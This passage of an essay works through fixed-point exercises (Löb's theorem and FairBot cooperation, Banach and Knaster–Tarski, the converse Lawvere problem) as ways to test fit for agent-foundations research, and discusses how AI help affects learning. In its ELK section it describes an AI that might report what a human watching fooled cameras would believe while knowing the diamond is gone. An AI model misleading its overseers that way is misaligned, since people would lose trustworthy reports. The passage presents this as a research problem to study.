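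*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers a single round between two programs that can read each other's source code. A simple program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can't be exploited, but it is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one copy's code, which is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent also simulates, neither program ever finishes.

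Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The outcome is not obvious when FairBot plays against a copy of itself. Each copy seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on forever, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking a version of this question at several talks, to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the program would defect against its copy, but the copies cooperate. These were informal polls, but they are a good reason not to read much into a wrong first guess.

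Löb's theorem explains the result. Take a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement in its language. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself.

People who trust a proof system believe that, for every statement P, if P has a proof, then P is true. But by Löb's theorem, the system can prove this implication only for statements it can already prove. If it could prove the implication for 0 = 1, for example, it could also prove 0 = 1, which would make it useless.

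Now let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy".

1. By definition, FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Its opponent here is a copy of itself, so a proof of P would make P true.
2. The proof system can establish this by working through FairBot's code. So it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Each copy searches for a proof that the other cooperates, finds this one, and cooperates.

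The argument never assumes that either copy cooperates. Step 1 shows only that both would cooperate if there were a proof that they do, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

Löb's theorem itself has a short proof, which uses the same kind of self-reference as Cantor's table. A result called the diagonal lemma, also among the exercises, provides a sentence Q that is equivalent to "if Q has a proof, then P is true". Suppose that the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". The proof continues as follows:

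1. Suppose that Q has a proof. Then "if Q has a proof, then P is true" also has one, because it is equivalent to Q. The system can also check the proof of Q, and so can prove that Q has a proof. Together these give a proof of P.
2. The system can carry out step 1 itself. So it can prove "if Q has a proof, then P has a proof".
3. Combining this with the original assumption, it can prove "if Q has a proof, then P is true".
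4. That sentence is equivalent to Q, so the system has now proved Q.
5. It can check that proof too, and so can prove that Q has a proof. With step 3, this proves P.

The sentence Q is a fixed point because putting Q into the blank in "if ___ has a proof, then P is true" gives a sentence equivalent to Q.

Barasz and colleagues give another version of the argument in which the two FairBots do not need to have the same code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A proof of A would make B true, and a proof of B would make A true. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both true, so Löb's theorem applies to the combined statement. Barasz and colleagues credit the original result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

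If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch and colleagues prove that the copies still cooperate when each searches only up to a large enough length limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* provides the underlying theorem. The argument is still used, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives it in an appendix. Barasz and colleagues are cautious about its practical meaning because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

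The hard part is keeping "P is true" distinct from "P has a proof" through several steps of self-reference. Someone who can do this after some practice, and enjoys it, has good evidence that they suit the logical side of agent foundations. But the simplest proof in the paper takes two sentences once the solver has FairBot's definition and Löb's theorem.

FairBot's definition took much longer to find. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. By 1988 J. V. Howard had described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself. Slepnev and the others then replaced the vague idea of knowing that the other player will cooperate with a condition about what a program can prove. An exercise that begins with this definition doesn't test whether the solver could have thought of that replacement.

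It also leaves out most of the judging. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, though some people would call it decent behaviour. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. A cold virus could in principle mutate and make its host much sicker, so one can describe the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Nobody thinks the person should repay the virus by infecting their friends. The example is deliberately silly, but it makes the fair point that many things would count as a "player" under a loose enough definition.

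Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The first proof uses ordinary arithmetic, but the second needs a slightly stronger system. Proving that FairBot defects against the defector, for instance, requires ruling out a false proof that the defector cooperates. This depends on the consistency of ordinary arithmetic, which ordinary arithmetic cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PrudentBot used ordinary arithmetic for both proofs, it would no longer cooperate with its own copy. Running into this problem while trying to repair FairBot's fault is much closer to research than proving that FairBot cooperates with itself.

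### Changing an exercise after solving it

A solved exercise can provide more evidence of fit if the solver changes it by removing an assumption, asking whether the converse holds or altering a definition. Before working out the new answer, the solver writes down a prediction and the reason for it. Twenty minutes is often enough. The log should record the change, the prediction and what happened.

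Anybody can remove each assumption in turn, so doing it is weak evidence of fit. It is more informative if the solver picks a change that turns out to matter, gives the right reason for a prediction, or repairs a claim after breaking it. Even then, the solver is working with concepts somebody else chose, so the exercise only partly tests stating and judging.

Banach's theorem is a good one to practise on. It fails without completeness. On the numbers from 0 up to but not including 2, the function x/2 + 1 is still a contraction, but its only possible fixed point, 2, is missing. Weakening the contraction condition is more interesting, and Garrabrant makes it an exercise. The function f must still bring any two different points closer together, but it no longer has to shrink every distance by at least a fixed factor q below 1. Several people who posted answers found functions like this with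 no fixed point, such as x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards. It multiplies the distance between x and y by 1 − 1/(xy), which is always below 1 but gets arbitrarily close to it. Applying the function repeatedly from 1 gives 1, 2, 2.5, 2.9 and so on, and the numbers grow without limit even though the steps keep shrinking.

Many solvers would stop here, but they could also ask what extra assumption would make the theorem true. Compactness is enough. A space is compact if every infinite sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. nLab's *fixed point* page has a short proof. On a compact space, some point x minimizes the distance from x to f(x). If x and f(x) were different, applying f to both would bring them closer together, so the distance from f(x) to f(f(x)) would be smaller than that minimum, which is impossible. So f(x) = x.

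Knowing this helps a solver catch mistakes. One posted answer to Garrabrant's exercise proposes a different counterexample, in which the points are infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and two strings are closer the longer they agree from the start. The function shifts every string one place to the right. This brings any two different strings closer together, but not by a fixed factor q below 1. But the space is compact, so the function must have a fixed point. If the shift puts a 0 in the empty first place, the fixed point is the string of all 0s. The solver had carefully checked that the distances shrink, but only asserted that there was no fixed point.

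Sometimes a change shows that a proof needs less than it seemed to. Higuchi points out that the proof of Lawvere's theorem uses only the row of the table that matches h, so for any particular g we needn't assume that the table contains every function. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, observes that Cantor's argument doesn't need the diagonal, because the new row only has to differ from every existing row somewhere. In the table above, flipping row 1's entry in column 0, row 2's entry in column 1 and row 0's entry in column 2 gives 0, 1, 0, which is also missing from the table. Yanofsky then asks whether self-reference plays a role in these arguments, and leaves the question open. A solver who reached that question alone would have gone from a routine exercise to asking what the theorem means.

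Converses are harder. A function can have exactly one fixed point, and repeating it from anywhere can lead there, without the function being a contraction under the usual distance. For example, the function that sends (x, y) to (2y, 0) takes every point of the plane to (0, 0) within two steps, but it first moves (0, 1) to (2, 0), twice as far away. Instead of giving up on the converse, we can change the distance. If we define the distance between two points as their horizontal difference plus four times their vertical difference, the same function at least halves every distance. *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (2017) proves a general converse, which guarantees that a suitable distance exists but, in its general form, doesn't construct one. Looking for a distance that works in a particular case tests someone's ability to choose a space much better than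 the original theorem does. Asking for a converse to Lawvere's theorem leads to a research problem, the converse Lawvere problem.

The cooperation result is especially easy to vary, since anyone can invent a new program and ask how it would play. If the programs act only on what they can prove about each other's behaviour, the reader can also check the answer. Soares notes that results from provability logic make it possible to work out in quadratic time what two such programs do. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a computer program that two of them wrote.

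Critch and colleagues try a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other if they search far enough for a proof, even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default. The proof is the same as before, with P now the statement "this program defects against its copy". A proof of P would make P true, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, and both copies find it and defect.

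An obvious next step is to match this program against FairBot, with both searching for proofs up to the same large length. Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, but they listed the question as open in 2022. An argument from symmetry fails, even though the two definitions look like mirror images, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker that both programs use.

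## Deciding what help to allow: solutions, study partners and AI systems

Few people work through a problem set entirely alone, and there is no good reason they should. They ask friends, read posted answers, or paste the exercise into an AI system. How much they can conclude about their fit from solving an exercise depends mostly on which part of the solution came from this help.

### What a hint leaves to find

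A theorem of Knaster and Tarski is a good example because it needs no background beyond sets. A host invites some people to a party. For any guest list A, let F(A) be everyone who would come if they expected exactly the people in A to be there. Suppose that expecting extra guests never makes anyone stay away, so adding names to A never removes anyone from F(A). The exercise is to show that some list is a fixed point, meaning that if people expect that list, exactly those people come.

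For the proof, call a list safe if everyone on it would come when they expect that list, whether or not other people would come too. Let U contain everyone who is on at least one safe list. Each person in U would come if they expected their own safe list, and U only adds guests to that list, so they would also come if they expected U. So U is safe, which means that F(U) contains everyone in U. Adding names to the expected list never makes anyone stay away, so F(F(U)) contains everyone in F(U), and F(U) is therefore safe too. Since U contains everyone on any safe list, it contains everyone in F(U), so F(U) = U.

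A friend could offer any of these hints:

- Try it with two or three people.
- Look at the safe lists.
- Combine all the safe lists into one list, U.
- Apply F to U and ask whether the result is safe.

Four people who needed different numbers of hints would all hand in the same proof. Someone who needs only the suggestion to try a small case has found every idea in it. Someone who is told about safe lists still has to think of combining them. For someone who is told about U, applying F to it is the only idea left to find, and someone who needs the last hint just has to check the details.

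An unfinished attempt can be better evidence than a finished proof. Many solvers start with an empty list and apply F repeatedly. This adds the people who would come to an empty party, then those who would come if the first group did, and so on. The list never loses anyone, so with finitely many people it must stop growing at a fixed point. With infinitely many people it may never stop, so the argument is incomplete. Still, a solver who finds this argument alone has probably done more than one who completes the general proof after hearing about U, although a log that records only whether the problem was solved would rank the second solver higher.

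### Solutions, partners and mentors

In *Fixed Point Exercises*, Garrabrant asked commenters to hide all solutions and partial solutions behind spoiler tags. Someone who reads a solution before trying the exercise can test little more than whether they can follow and remember it. Reading one after a serious attempt does no harm, and a shorter proof may show the solver that their own included unnecessary steps. Posted answers are sometimes wrong, like the one about shifted strings of 0s and 1s, so checking one carefully is also a small test of judgement.

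Garrabrant's first suggestion for using the exercises was to do them in a local group. But one person may say the key idea after ten minutes, and by the end of the evening everyone feels that they proved the theorem. In *How Will We Judge?*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes a similar problem for hiring committees, who find it hard to tell who did what because papers in theoretical computer science list authors alphabetically. A study group can avoid most of this confusion if everyone works silently for the first 20 minutes and writes down what they have before anyone talks.

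Company also affects enjoyment. Someone who has had eight pleasant evenings of mathematics with friends may have enjoyed the company more than the mathematics. Studying alone can make mathematics less enjoyable, as it may have done for the Illinois student. Trying a few sessions of each kind would help to separate enjoyment of the mathematics from the effect of company.

A mentor can give the smallest hint that gets a person moving and, unlike the solver, has usually seen other beginners. But mentors tend to be kind. Fortnow says that recommenders in computer science write the most positive letter they can without lying, and a mentor probably does something similar with an anxious beginner. Asking a mentor "Which step of this could I not defend?" is likely to get a more useful answer than asking "Am I good enough?"

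### When an AI system can write the whole proof

An AI system can fill any of these roles, and it can also do the exercise itself. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released new results by an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The manuscripts include solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

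These were research problems, many of them old. Introductory textbook exercises are far easier, and their solutions are often already online. So a correct written proof is no longer evidence, on its own, that whoever submits it could have found it or even understands it. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, goes further, saying that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks.

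People testing their own fit can mislead themselves by cheating, even with nobody to impress. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised in one of three ways: with their books and notes, with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or with a version prompted with the solutions and teachers' advice and set up to give hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

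Students who used the ordinary chat interface scored 48% higher in practice than students who had only books and notes, but 17% lower on the exam. Students who used the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice, but did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI. Users of the ordinary interface did not think they had learned less, and users of the hint-giving version thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

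Newer experiments fit this only partly. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a class based on group problem-solving. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, judging by tests straight after each lesson. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and were not significantly faster. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations scored much better than those who had the assistant write their code, although they may simply have been more eager to learn.

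These results suggest that AI help can be harmless or very useful when it leaves the hard step to the learner, and tends to reduce learning when it removes that step. None of the three studies followed people for long, and the school students used a model that is now old. The tests also covered the same kind of material that people had just practised, so they provide little evidence about skill at choosing a definition. But the gap between practice scores and exam scores is reason enough for someone testing their fit to log aided and unaided work separately.

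### How committees check understanding

Conference organizers have faced the same problem at a larger scale. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, it did so because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

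STOC lets everyone involved use AI, but each paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the main difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves, and reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone. But an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step in the proof needs a particular assumption.

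Live questioning is harder to prepare for. Fortnow quotes a statement in which a group of theory faculty advise hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them. They suggest a "chalk talk" at the board or longer mathematical interviews. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November 2026 that the Chicago mathematician Frank Calegari thinks a 30-minute conversation is enough to tell people with a research vision from people who mass-produce weak results. That is one professor's opinion, but a beginner can borrow the idea, since it takes only half an hour.

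### A protocol

Before starting an exercise, the solver asks a friend or an AI system to write four hints, from vaguest to most specific, and a full proof, and to save them in a file for later. This works better than asking an AI system for "a small hint" when stuck, because the reply may contain the whole idea and the solver can ask for more help within seconds.

1. **Unaided attempt, 45 minutes.** The solver may look up definitions and earlier theorems, but may not search for the exercise or discuss it. At the end, they write down what they proved, what they tried and where they think the gap is.
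2. **Hints, one at a time.** They work for about ten minutes after each hint and record the first one that is enough. If none is, they read the full proof.
3. **Checking.** They mark the step they trust least, and only then ask a person or an AI system to look for errors. Finding a weak step in one's own proof is part of the skill, and a check that comes too early hides it.
4. **Reconstruction, a week later.** The solver explains the proof aloud for ten minutes, with a list of definitions but no other notes, to someone who interrupts.

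The last stage is a stricter form of rewriting a proof from a blank page. For the party exercise, the listener might ask what goes wrong if expecting one guest can make another stay away. A solver who understands the proof should be able to come up with an example such as Ann coming only if she expects Bob, and Bob coming only if he doesn't expect Ann. None of the four possible guest lists is then a fixed point. If nobody is available, an AI system can ask the questions, as long as the solver tells it not to supply answers. Someone who freezes when speaking can explain the proof and answer the questions in writing.

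Following all of this for every exercise would take too long. Two a week is plenty, which gives about eight entries in a four-week trial. Part of an invented log might look like this:

| Exercise | Unaided attempt | Help that was enough | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes along a row | Complete proof in 20 minutes | None | Complete |
| Guest lists | Proved it for finitely many people | "Combine all the safe lists" | Complete; found the Ann and Bob example |
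| Coloured triangles | No idea how to begin | Full proof | Recited the steps; couldn't explain why the number had to be odd |

The guest-list entry is the most encouraging. The solver needed a large hint, but they found a real partial result alone and later understood the proof well enough to break the theorem. The triangle entry is poor, but one such entry means little. If vague hints become enough after a few weeks, the solver is improving. If they can follow everything but still need to be given the construction each time, their weakness is probably in finding ideas. They could not have learned this from a log of completed exercises.

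A person should also do one or two exercises with unlimited AI help and record them in a separate part of the log. Researchers now use these tools, and some people who dislike being stuck alone for 45 minutes may enjoy checking an AI-generated proof.

### Whether unaided proofs still matter

A candidate could fairly ask why they should spend a month on a skill that their future colleagues may leave to software. If an AI system proves the lemmas, a theorist could spend most of the day choosing which statements to prove and deciding whether the results mean anything. The first stage of the protocol would then measure a skill the job hardly uses, and would wrongly discourage people with good judgement who are slow at proofs. The mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), argues that standards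 of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and arguments too long for any one person to absorb fully.

Nguyen was answering *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a September 2026 declaration by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They say that years of training have also developed the ability to ask new questions. On this view, a student who skips the proofs misses the practice that teaches them what to ask.

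The medallists all learned mathematics by proving things themselves, so their experience cannot show that no other route works. Their case is strongest where a statement is wrong or empty. For example, the proof of Lawvere's theorem for ordinary sets is correct, and a computer could verify every line, but the theorem's assumption holds only in a trivial case. A proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but someone still has to ask whether anything interesting satisfies them. An AI system will often answer that question if asked, so the scarce skill may be suspicion more than proof technique. The main disagreement is over whether people can learn to be suspicious in the right places without having proved a lot of theorems, and the experiments on learning with AI did not test this.

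Employers have not settled the matter either. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that junior researchers don't know how committees will value work if the applicant didn't come up with the proofs. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) wants committees to name in job advertisements the activities they expect to stay valuable as AI improves, but few beginners can wait for them to do so.

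For now, it seems sensible to give speed at unaided proofs less weight than a mentor would have in 2018, and to test directly how well the solver judges which claims to doubt. A friend or an AI system can prepare six short claims, some of them false. The solver then has ten minutes per claim to say whether they believe it and why, before anyone tries to prove it. One claim might be that every non-decreasing function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, even if the function jumps. This is true, by almost the same argument as for the guest lists. It is false if the endpoint 1 is left out, because (x + 1)/2 moves every number closer to 1 and so has no fixed point. Whoever prepares the claims should check the answers carefully, since a mistake would spoil the exercise.

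A solver who often needs hints but reliably catches false claims has a decent reason to continue. Someone who proves things quickly but accepts whatever claims they are given has more reason to worry than a few years ago, because AI systems can already do that kind of proving.

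## Attempting a problem from an open list

A person can try a problem from a published list to find out how they work when they don't know whether a solution exists. The problem only needs to have been unsolved when the list was published, so the trial is useful even if the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is right that no list of the real problems exists. Lists differ mainly in how fully their authors have formulated the problems.

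### From a precise question to a research area

The *Fixed Points* contents page lists the exercises and an open problem that Garrabrant calls the converse Lawvere problem. It is a yes-or-no question that can be stated in one sentence, so the solver does not have to choose any definitions, and a proof either way would settle it.

In *Alignment research exercises* (2022), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo lists a few dozen questions and rates their difficulty from one to three stars. Some have standard answers. In one of these, a one-star exercise, 1,000 people each own a left shoe, 1,001 people each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. The task is to find a division of the money that no group could improve on by leaving and trading among themselves. If any one right-shoe owner drops out, the other 2,000 people can still make 1,000 pairs and earn the full $10,000. They will not accept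 less, so that owner gets nothing. The same is true of every right-shoe owner, so each left-shoe owner gets $10.

Another of Ngo's exercises has two parts. The one-star part is to explain why the usual convergence proofs for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, stop working if rewards can depend on the system's own parameters. The three-star part is to look for limiting assumptions that might lead to interesting theoretical results. It gives the solver no claim to prove, so the solver must decide what counts as interesting. Ngo had not tried all the exercises and tells readers to keep asking whether each one is useful.

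Ngo also gives three stars to producing a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that the nonprofit Alignment Research Center set out in a long report in 2021. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras in the vault will show. If a thief hung a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the system might know that the diamond was gone while a person watching the screen saw nothing wrong. The goal is to train the system to report what it knows. The report doesn't formally define success, but it does describe a working method in which one person proposes a way of training the system, another describes a case in which it would fail, and the first repairs the proposal or starts again.

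A simple proposal is to train the system to answer questions in cases where people know the right answer. This fails if the system learns to say what a person watching the screen would believe. Those answers are also right in the training cases, so the problem appears only once a thief has fooled the cameras. One possible repair is to favour the simpler way of answering, but predicting a person's beliefs might be simpler than translating the system's own knowledge. A few rounds of proposals and objections involve much more stating and judging of ideas than a proof exercise does, and a second person can check every round.

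The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, describes whole research areas, such as computational complexity, learning theory and game theory. Someone who picks computational complexity might ask how well a judge with little computing power can check the arguments of a more capable AI system. They would still have to define the judge, the arguments and what counts as checking, so settling on a precise question could take up much of the trial.

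### The converse Lawvere problem

Garrabrant's problem is about agents that observe each other. Let X be the collection of all possible agents, and let E(a, x) be the probability that agent a cooperates when it meets agent x. These probabilities form a table like Cantor's, with a row and a column for every agent. Row a is agent a's policy, since it lists how likely a is to cooperate with each agent.

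Garrabrant wants the table to meet two conditions. A small change in either agent should change the probability only slightly, so E has to be continuous. There should also be an agent for every continuous policy, so every continuous function from X to the interval [0, 1] has to appear as a row. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) asks whether any such X exists. In the official wording, the question is whether there is a topological space X (a set with enough structure to say which functions are continuous) with a continuous surjection from X to the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. Garrabrant offers the table version to people who would rather not think about the topology of that function space.

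Cantor's diagonal argument would show that the answer is no, but it fails when the entries are probabilities. The argument flips the diagonal, replacing each E(x, x) with 1 − E(x, x), to produce a row missing from the table. If the flipped diagonal were row a, then E(a, a) would equal 1 − E(a, a). This is impossible if every entry is 0 or 1, but probabilities allow E(a, a) to be 1/2. To get a contradiction, we would need a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point, and the argument about colour changes showed that there isn't one.

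The problem's name comes from this gap. By Lawvere's theorem, a table containing every row would guarantee that every continuous function from the interval to itself has a fixed point. We already know that these functions have fixed points, but we don't know whether such a table exists. If it did, it would connect two families of results that researchers in agent foundations have had to use separately. The first includes Cantor's theorem, Löb's theorem, and FairBot's cooperation, and the second includes Brouwer's theorem, the existence of equilibria in games, and logical induction.

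Garrabrant also gives a quick way to check any proposed X. If the table's entries were points on a circle instead of probabilities, no such table could exist, by Lawvere's theorem, because a quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point. Any construction that would work equally well for a circle therefore contains a mistake.

### Answers to nearly the same question

Garrabrant originally asked for exactly one agent per policy, with similar policies always belonging to similar agents. Sam Eisenstat proved that this is impossible. If it were possible, Lawvere's construction would choose a fixed point for every continuous function on the interval, and the choice would vary continuously with the function, but no such choice exists. For example, a function's graph might be low and flat on the left, rise steeply in the middle, and be higher and flat on the right. As the whole graph slides upwards,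 the function starts with only a low fixed point and ends with only a high one. Both exist for a while in between, but they are far apart when the low one vanishes, so the chosen point has to jump.

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, gives a proof that the answer to the question as posed is also no. Lawvere's argument is constructive and produces the fixed point from the table, but no constructive method finds a fixed point for every continuous function. The table would therefore have to contain the missing information, and McCallum argues that it cannot. The proof is a single dense paragraph of mathematical logic. Higuchi describes the result but does not reproduce the argument, so writing it out in full would be a worthwhile project for someone with the background.

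McCallum also gives a positive answer to a weaker question, in which the same agents have two topologies, a finer one for when an agent acts and a coarser one for when others observe it. The agents are uncountably long strings of 0s and 1s. A commenter on the original problem had earlier proposed the same construction as a complete solution, but reduced the claim to the two-topology version after Alex Mennen pointed out a flaw.

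Other people changed the setting, as in Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), which replaces continuity with computability. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a randomized program is to output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle, and it may answer at random in borderline cases. If the agents are programs with access to such an oracle, one table can contain every policy that these programs can compute. Eisenstat considers this equally satisfying for studying agents that reason about each other. Brouwer's theorem follows from the table, but the reasoning is circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist already uses a generalization of it.

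The most recent variant comes from pure mathematics. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024, revised April 2026) constructs a mathematical universe with a weaker logic that has neither the law of excluded middle nor the axiom of countable choice. In that universe, a single list numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on contains every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each sequence is a function from the whole numbers to [0, 1], so the list is a table of the required kind, with the whole numbers as agents. Brouwer's theorem therefore follows from Lawvere's.

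The answer depends on what "continuous" means and which logic one allows. Deciding which of these results would satisfy someone who cares about agents takes judgement, and a beginner could write a useful page about that choice without proving anything new.

### A hundred-hour trial

Charlie Rogers-Smith describes a trial that suits most of these problems in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). The reader spends about 50 hours reading about one alignment topic, then about 50 hours trying to say something new and interesting about it. If that is too hard on a mathematical topic, they can write a clear summary of existing work instead. Rogers-Smith, crediting the researcher Rohin Shah, advises people not to conclude much from ending up with little to say. The trial is mostly for finding out whether they enjoy the work and whether it feels productive. Rogers-Smith prefaces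 the advice on testing fit for theoretical work with "I don't really know, sorry".

Finding nothing new on an open problem is only weak evidence against fit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 people in 100 would do well at the research, and that 3 of those 10 find something new in 50 hours, as do 5 of the other 90. Finding something then raises a person's chance of being suitable from 10% to about 38% (3 out of 8), while finding nothing lowers it only to about 8% (7 out of 92), because most of the suitable people also found nothing. Giving up on a textbook that nearly every suitable person finishes is much stronger evidence against fit.

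Rogers-Smith does not divide up the hours. One way to do it is to have the solver hand something to a reader at each stage:

| Hours | What the solver does | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Reads the problem and its motivation; searches for existing solutions | One page stating the problem in the solver's own words, with an example |
| 11–50 | Reads the background and the partial results | Three pages on what people have tried and where it failed, ending with three smaller questions |
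| 51–65 | Tries the simplest cases | Proofs, or an account of where each attempt broke down |
| 66–85 | Works on the most promising of the smaller questions | Half a page every five hours on what has changed |
| 86–100 | Writes up | Three to five pages that somebody new to the problem could follow |

At six hours a week this takes about four months, and full time about three weeks. After 10 hours, the solver should change problems if somebody has already solved this one, or if they can't say why anyone wants the answer. After 50 hours, they explain the problem to the reader for ten minutes without notes. A solver who can't do this yet should spend the second half writing a summary instead of attempting the problem. After 65 hours, the solver chooses one question to work on, since it is easy to spend the remaining time switching between several half-formed ideas.

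The best reader is somebody who works on the topic. A mathematician from another field can say whether the proofs are right, but not whether the results matter. Useful questions for either reader include "Which claim here do you believe least?" and "What would you have tried next?" Rogers-Smith suggests that learners make it easy for people to tell them they are not on track, for example by saying how much it would help to switch early to something more suitable.

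Precise problems are the easiest to give to an AI system, so someone may solve the chosen problem during the trial. Scientific American reports that AI companies are searching the mathematical literature for open problems their models can solve. It describes one recent proof as combining methods that people had already tried and getting slightly more out of them. A solver who wants to try the problem on an AI system should wait until the end of the trial. If the system succeeds, the solver's own partial results are still evidence about fit, since the solver found them without it.

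### What to record when no solution comes

The converse Lawvere problem shows how much a person can bring back without solving the problem they chose.

Special cases are usually the easiest place to start. Suppose the agents are the points of the interval [0, 1]. The table is then a continuous function on a square, so there is some distance d such that no row changes by as much as 1/2 between two points closer than d. A policy that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance shorter than d is continuous but too steep to be a row, so the interval does not work.

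On the whole real line, there may be no single d that works for every agent, because rows far from the centre could be steeper. But for each positive integer n, some distance works for every agent between −n and n if we consider only opponents between n and n + 1. We build a policy that, within each such stretch of opponents, climbs from 0 to 1 over less than that distance and then comes back down. Every agent lies between −n and n for some n, and its row isn't steep enough between n and n + 1 to match the policy. So the real line fails as well. The proof is a diagonal argument that uses steepness instead of flipping. A solver who found it alone after 60 hours would have good evidence of fit, even though the proof leaves the general question open.

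Failed constructions can be useful too. In the comments on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, one person proposed a space of infinitely many separate open intervals and pointed out which steps were still unproved. They later withdrew the idea and linked to a proof that rules out every manifold (roughly, a space that looks like ordinary flat space up close). The steepness argument also rules out the separate intervals, if we put one steep climb well inside each interval.

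Notes on a counterexample should make clear exactly what it refutes. Another commenter replaced continuity with a stricter condition and argued that the answer is then no for a large class of spaces, sketching how to build a missing row. A reply described a space and a table in which the supposedly missing row is present. This refuted the argument as written, but the claim could still have been true.

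A reduction shows that solving one problem would be enough to solve another. One comment reduces the open problem to finding a space X with two properties. First, X has a table whose entries are points of X and whose rows include every continuous function from X to X. Second, X contains a copy of the interval [0, 1], and a continuous function r sends all of X into that copy without moving the points already there. Any policy is then a function from X to X, so it appears as a row of the table. Applying r to every entry gives a table of probabilities that still contains every policy. The reduction doesn't produce such an X, but it gives the solver something more specific to look for. Another commenter noted that domain theory already has spaces with the first property.

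Sometimes the most valuable result is a sharper statement of the problem. Garrabrant found one while looking for a fairer FairBot, an agent that cooperates with each opponent with exactly the probability that the opponent cooperates with it. For any agent A, the original conditions guarantee an agent that treats each opponent the way that opponent treats A, but they don't guarantee that this agent could be A itself. *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017) therefore adds a stronger condition, that for any continuous rule assigning a policy to every agent, at least one agent already has the policy the rule assigns it. If the rule assigns each agent A the policy "treat each opponent the way it treats A", that agent is the fair one. The condition also guarantees an agent that cooperates with exactly the probability that its opponent defects against it. When these two agents meet, each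 cooperates with probability 1/2.

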